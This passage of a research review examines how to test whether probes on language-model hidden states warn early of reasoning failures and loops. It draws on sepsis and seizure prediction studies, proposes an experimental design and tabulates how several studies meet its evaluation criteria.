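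A signal can predict failure well and still give little warning. De Negri and colleagues trained 27 versions of their loop probe on Apertus and ranked them by AUROC and by the share of tokens they flagged just before a loop. The two rankings correlated at only 0.33, where 1 would mean an identical order. When the researchers moved one version from layer to layer, its AUROC stayed above 0.96, but it flagged seven times as many tokens before a loop at the best layer as at the worst.

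An alarm that comes after the onset can still warn a reader before they notice the error. In the triangle solution, an alarm at step 7 comes after both possible onsets but two steps before the pupil notices the negative length.

A signal can give useful warning of a failure without causing it, as a falling barometer does for a storm. Kirin used a probe to decide which finished answers to withhold, and accuracy on the remaining 70% rose by 4.2 percentage points. But every attempt to use the probe to improve answers as the model wrote them failed.

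Causation matters to anyone who wants to prevent failures by editing the signal, as Yuan and colleagues tried to do. It may also matter on new tasks, because a signal that is only correlated with failure in one setting may not be correlated with it in another.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Hospitals face the same problem with software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a new risk score for each patient every 20 minutes. They used records of 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan and compared scores from three periods:

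| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Doctors were counted as suspecting sepsis if they ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model's inputs include antibiotics, so some of its apparent early warning probably came from decisions that doctors had already made. A monitor on a reasoning trace can have the same flaw if it relies on phrases such as "wait, that can't be right", which any reader can see.

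Records also contain less information early in a stay, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third periods, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened even if it had not relied on the doctors.

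The AUROC may be below 0.5 because the researchers used the highest score in each period. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours and could have had many more chances to reach a high score. The comparison model was scored the same way, so the difference between the two models' drops is better evidence than either AUROC alone.

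Using only the highest score can also make a model look better than it is. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of the Epic model on 31,951 stays. Its AUROC was 0.86 when they used the highest score from each stay, but 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours. In their hospitals, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. The same problem arises when a language model's failing responses are much longer than its sound ones.

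A warning system can do well on the stricter test. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria and 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians showed suspicion. Most alarms were still false, because only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis at a threshold that caught 60% of cases.

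But staff in that study could see the alerts, so an alert may have prompted the order that counted as the doctor's first suspicion. A test of timing is cleaner if the monitor runs silently. For a language model, this means recording the alarm and letting the response finish, because if the software stops the response, we can't tell whether or when it would have failed.

### Which alarms count as correct predictions?

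Researchers predicting epileptic seizures must decide how far ahead an alarm may come. In *The seizure prediction characteristic*, Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues (2003) count a prediction as correct only if the seizure comes after a minimum delay, which leaves time to act, and within a stated window after that. The minimum delay might be a few seconds for an implanted device and longer for a patient who has to leave a swimming pool.

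The length of the window matters because random alarms will sometimes be right. If false alarms come at an average rate $r$ and the window has length $W$, the chance that at least one random alarm falls in the window is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rW}$$

With one false alarm per hour and a 50-minute prediction window, random alarms would appear to predict 57% of seizures, and alarms at regular hourly intervals would appear to predict 83%. For a language model with one false alarm per 2,000 tokens, random alarms would be followed by 22% of failures within the next 500 tokens and 63% within the next 2,000.

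Winterhalder and colleagues applied their rules to an existing method on 582 hours of brain recordings with 88 seizures. With a 30-minute window and a limit of 1 to 3.6 false alarms a day, the method predicted 21% to 42% of seizures. By the formula, random alarms would have predicted about 2% to 7%. The method evidently detected a real signal, but the researchers appear to have tuned its settings on the same recordings, which would make it perform better on them than on new ones.

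De Negri and colleagues' early-warning rate has no window limiting how early an alarm can come, so an alarm 3,000 tokens before a loop counts as much as one 100 tokens before it. They compensate by comparing every result with random alarms. A window would also show whether the alarm is related to the timing of the failure.

### Keeping the outcome out of the test

Annotators must label the onset without seeing the signal. If they can see that a probe's score jumps at step 7, they may look for an error there and find one, and the probe will then seem to have located the failure.

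Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) propose a strict way to do this in hospitals in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, though they have not yet tried it on data. For example, a reviewer might judge whether a patient is recovering normally on the third day after pancreatic surgery, using only results available by six that morning. Reviewers don't know which patients later had complications, and they commit to each judgement before seeing the next set of records.

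This gives an interval instead of an exact moment. Suppose reviewers see nothing wrong with a reasoning trace through step 3 and recognise a problem at step 6. An alarm by step 3 is an early warning. An alarm at step 5 may or may not be early, because the problem may have become recognisable at step 4, 5 or 6. An alarm after step 6 can still be useful if it comes before the intended reader notices the problem. Yang and colleagues stress that their interval marks when a change becomes recognisable, which may be after it begins. Annotators still have to read the whole trace to find the onset.

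The score at each token must depend only on the text up to that token. Otherwise, later text can make a signal look early. Kirin found a subtle leak of this kind in an earlier experiment on school mathematics. To hide the correct number from the probe, the software cut each answer where that number first appeared, or at the final-answer line if that came sooner. The cut-off point therefore depended on the correct answer, so the length of the remaining text could reveal whether the model had found it.

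Researchers should also set the threshold, choose the layer and define success before the final test. Otherwise, they can keep adjusting until some version gives an early alarm by luck. Subhnil and colleagues set a minimum AUROC gain of 0.05 in advance. One of their classifiers used finished failing traces to distinguish problems that were beyond the model from problems it lost partway through. It gained 0.055 on the 8B model and 0.049 on the 4B model, so only the 8B result passed, although both could easily have been called successes without a fixed margin.

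### Is the signal more than length or difficulty?

A probe can score well even on a fair test by tracking only the length of the response or the difficulty of the question. Researchers can check for this by holding simple rules based on length and difficulty to the same false-alarm limit as the probe and seeing whether the probe gives more early warnings than they do.

A strong text reader, such as a language model trained on the same examples, should be subject to the same limit. The hidden states reveal the problem earlier than the text does only if the probe raises its alarm before the text reader does.

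To control for both length and difficulty, researchers can pair each failing response $i$ with a sound answer to the same question and compare their scores at the same token position, $d$ tokens before the failure begins:

$$\Delta(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s_i^{\text{fail}}(o_i - d) - s_i^{\text{sound}}(o_i - d)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $o_i$ is the onset in the failing response and $s_i$ is the score. The sound response must not have ended before position $o_i$.

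If the probe only recognises hard questions, the average gap is zero at every distance. If the gap is 0.2 at 1,000 tokens before the onset and still 0.2 at 100 tokens, something such as a poor choice of method distinguishes the failing attempts well in advance, but the signal doesn't show when the error is coming. A signal of the approaching error should produce a gap that grows over that stretch, for example from 0 to 0.2. That growth could still come from wording that a careful reader would notice, so the text reader needs the same test.

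### When the label is less precise than the lead

Any error in the onset label goes straight into the measured lead:

$$\text{measured lead} = \text{true lead} + (\text{labelled onset} - \text{true onset})$$

If the label is 500 tokens late, an alarm 200 tokens after the real onset will look like a warning 300 tokens ahead.

Checking by hand, De Negri and colleagues found ten Apertus labels that were 380 to 1,250 tokens late. Their standard probe's median lead on Apertus was only 172 tokens, so in any of those ten responses the label error could have made a late alarm look like an early warning.

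Ten responses out of 139 are too few to move a median far, but they can affect other measures. When the reviewers' labels replaced the automatic ones, the share of Apertus tokens that the monitors flagged just before a loop fell by up to 5 percentage points on familiar tasks and up to 12 points on unfamiliar tasks, where Apertus had only 24 loops. For Llama and Mistral, where the automatic labels were better, the share changed by about one point at most.

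Collecting more responses reduces the effect of random label errors but not of labels that are consistently late. Sepsis research may have this bias. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who reviewed eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. At two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, alarms came a median of only 1.9 and 4.2 hours before the patient met the same definition. An alarm can therefore come well before the official onset but after doctors would already have started treatment.

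For reasoning errors, a signal's lead must be especially long to be convincing, because annotators often disagree about where the error is. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 43% of the time. If each step has at least 400 tokens, as in Subhnil and colleagues' traces, a one-step disagreement spans more tokens than the median leads on loops. The safest approach is to measure the lead from the earliest step any annotator chose.

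A result also has to hold on new tasks and new models, because a probe can learn patterns specific to one dataset. Thresholds transfer especially poorly. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second Epic model needed a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another.

### An experiment on reasoning errors

One experiment could combine these tests. Subhnil and colleagues have public traces from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and more than 800 of the 4B traces have a labelled unrecoverable step. Researchers could start by using these traces to train the probe and choose its layer, then write down every remaining choice before collecting test data.

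The test would use new problems that each model solves in 25% to 75% of attempts, usually within 4,000 tokens. For each of 500 problems per model, the researchers would take one failing attempt and one sound attempt that is still running when the failure begins. All attempts would run to the end, even if the monitor raised an alarm.

Each failing attempt would get two onsets:

- The first is the earliest error that the model never corrects and that the wrong answer depends on. Three annotators would read the complete trace without seeing the probe's scores, and the onset would be the start of the earliest step that any of them chose.
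- The second is the unrecoverable step. The researchers would estimate it from 32 fresh rollouts after each step, with the same token limit as the original attempt.

Other readers would see the same traces one step at a time and record when they first noticed a problem. Their answers would show whether an alarm that came after the onset still came before a careful reader noticed the problem. Sound attempts would be mixed in so that readers couldn't assume every trace contained a fatal error. If reading a trace takes 20 minutes, the three annotators would need about 1,000 hours in total for each model's 1,000 traces.

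The monitor would raise false alarms on at most 5% of sound attempts in a separate validation set. An alarm would count as a warning only if it came between 50 and 1,000 tokens before the onset. The same limits would apply to four alternatives: random alarms, token entropy, a rule that combines the question's difficulty with the number of tokens so far, and a language model trained to judge the partial text.

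The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. For paired results, the number of pairs needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2 \, q}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference to detect and $q$ is the share of pairs in which the two results disagree. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With $d = 0.10$ and $q = 0.30$, the test needs about 315 pairs. Starting with 500 leaves room to discard 30% because of disputed labels, as Zheng and colleagues had to do. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 1,260 pairs.

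The possible results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| At least 10 points more warnings in failing attempts than in sound ones, and than from any alternative, for both onsets | The signal leads the error |
| More warnings in failing attempts, but no more than the text reader gives | The warning is real, but the text contains it too |
| Warnings before the unrecoverable step but not before the first error | The signal detects an error while the model can still recover |
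| Failing attempts set off more alarms, but mostly in their opening tokens | The signal predicts failure but not its timing |
| Almost no difference between failing and sound attempts | A 10-point lead is unlikely |

With 350 usable pairs, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% interval of about plus or minus 6 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a 10-point lead. A measured difference of 5 points would be inconclusive. If the signal did lead the error, the next step would be to repeat the experiment, under the same written plan, on science questions and on a model from another family.

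### What the main studies have tested

In the table below, "passes" means that a study met the condition, and "fails" means that it ran the comparison but the result did not support a lead. "Partly" means that the study ran only some of the test or had mixed results. For example, Sourav and Balwani set their threshold on separate problems but didn't report false alarms, and Itkin allowed so many false alarms that the monitor would interrupt most sound responses. "Unclear" means that the evidence doesn't show whether the study met the condition.

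| Test | Yuan and colleagues | Subhnil and colleagues | Kirin | De Negri and colleagues | Sourav and Balwani | Itkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset labelled without sight of the signal | Not run | Passes | Not run | Passes | Not run | Passes |
| Scores use only the text so far | Passes | Partly | Passes | Passes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Threshold fixed beforehand at a stated false-alarm rate | Not run | Not run | Not run | Passes | Partly | Partly |
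| Better than length, difficulty and a strong text reader | Partly | Fails | Fails | Partly | Not run | Not run |
| Failing and sound answers to the same question, at the same position | Partly | Partly | Passes | Not run | Partly | Not run |
| Signal rises towards the onset | Not run | Fails | Not run | Partly | Not run | Not run |
| Label error smaller than the lead | Not run | Not run | Not run | Partly | Not run | Not run |
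| Result holds on new tasks and models | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Not run |
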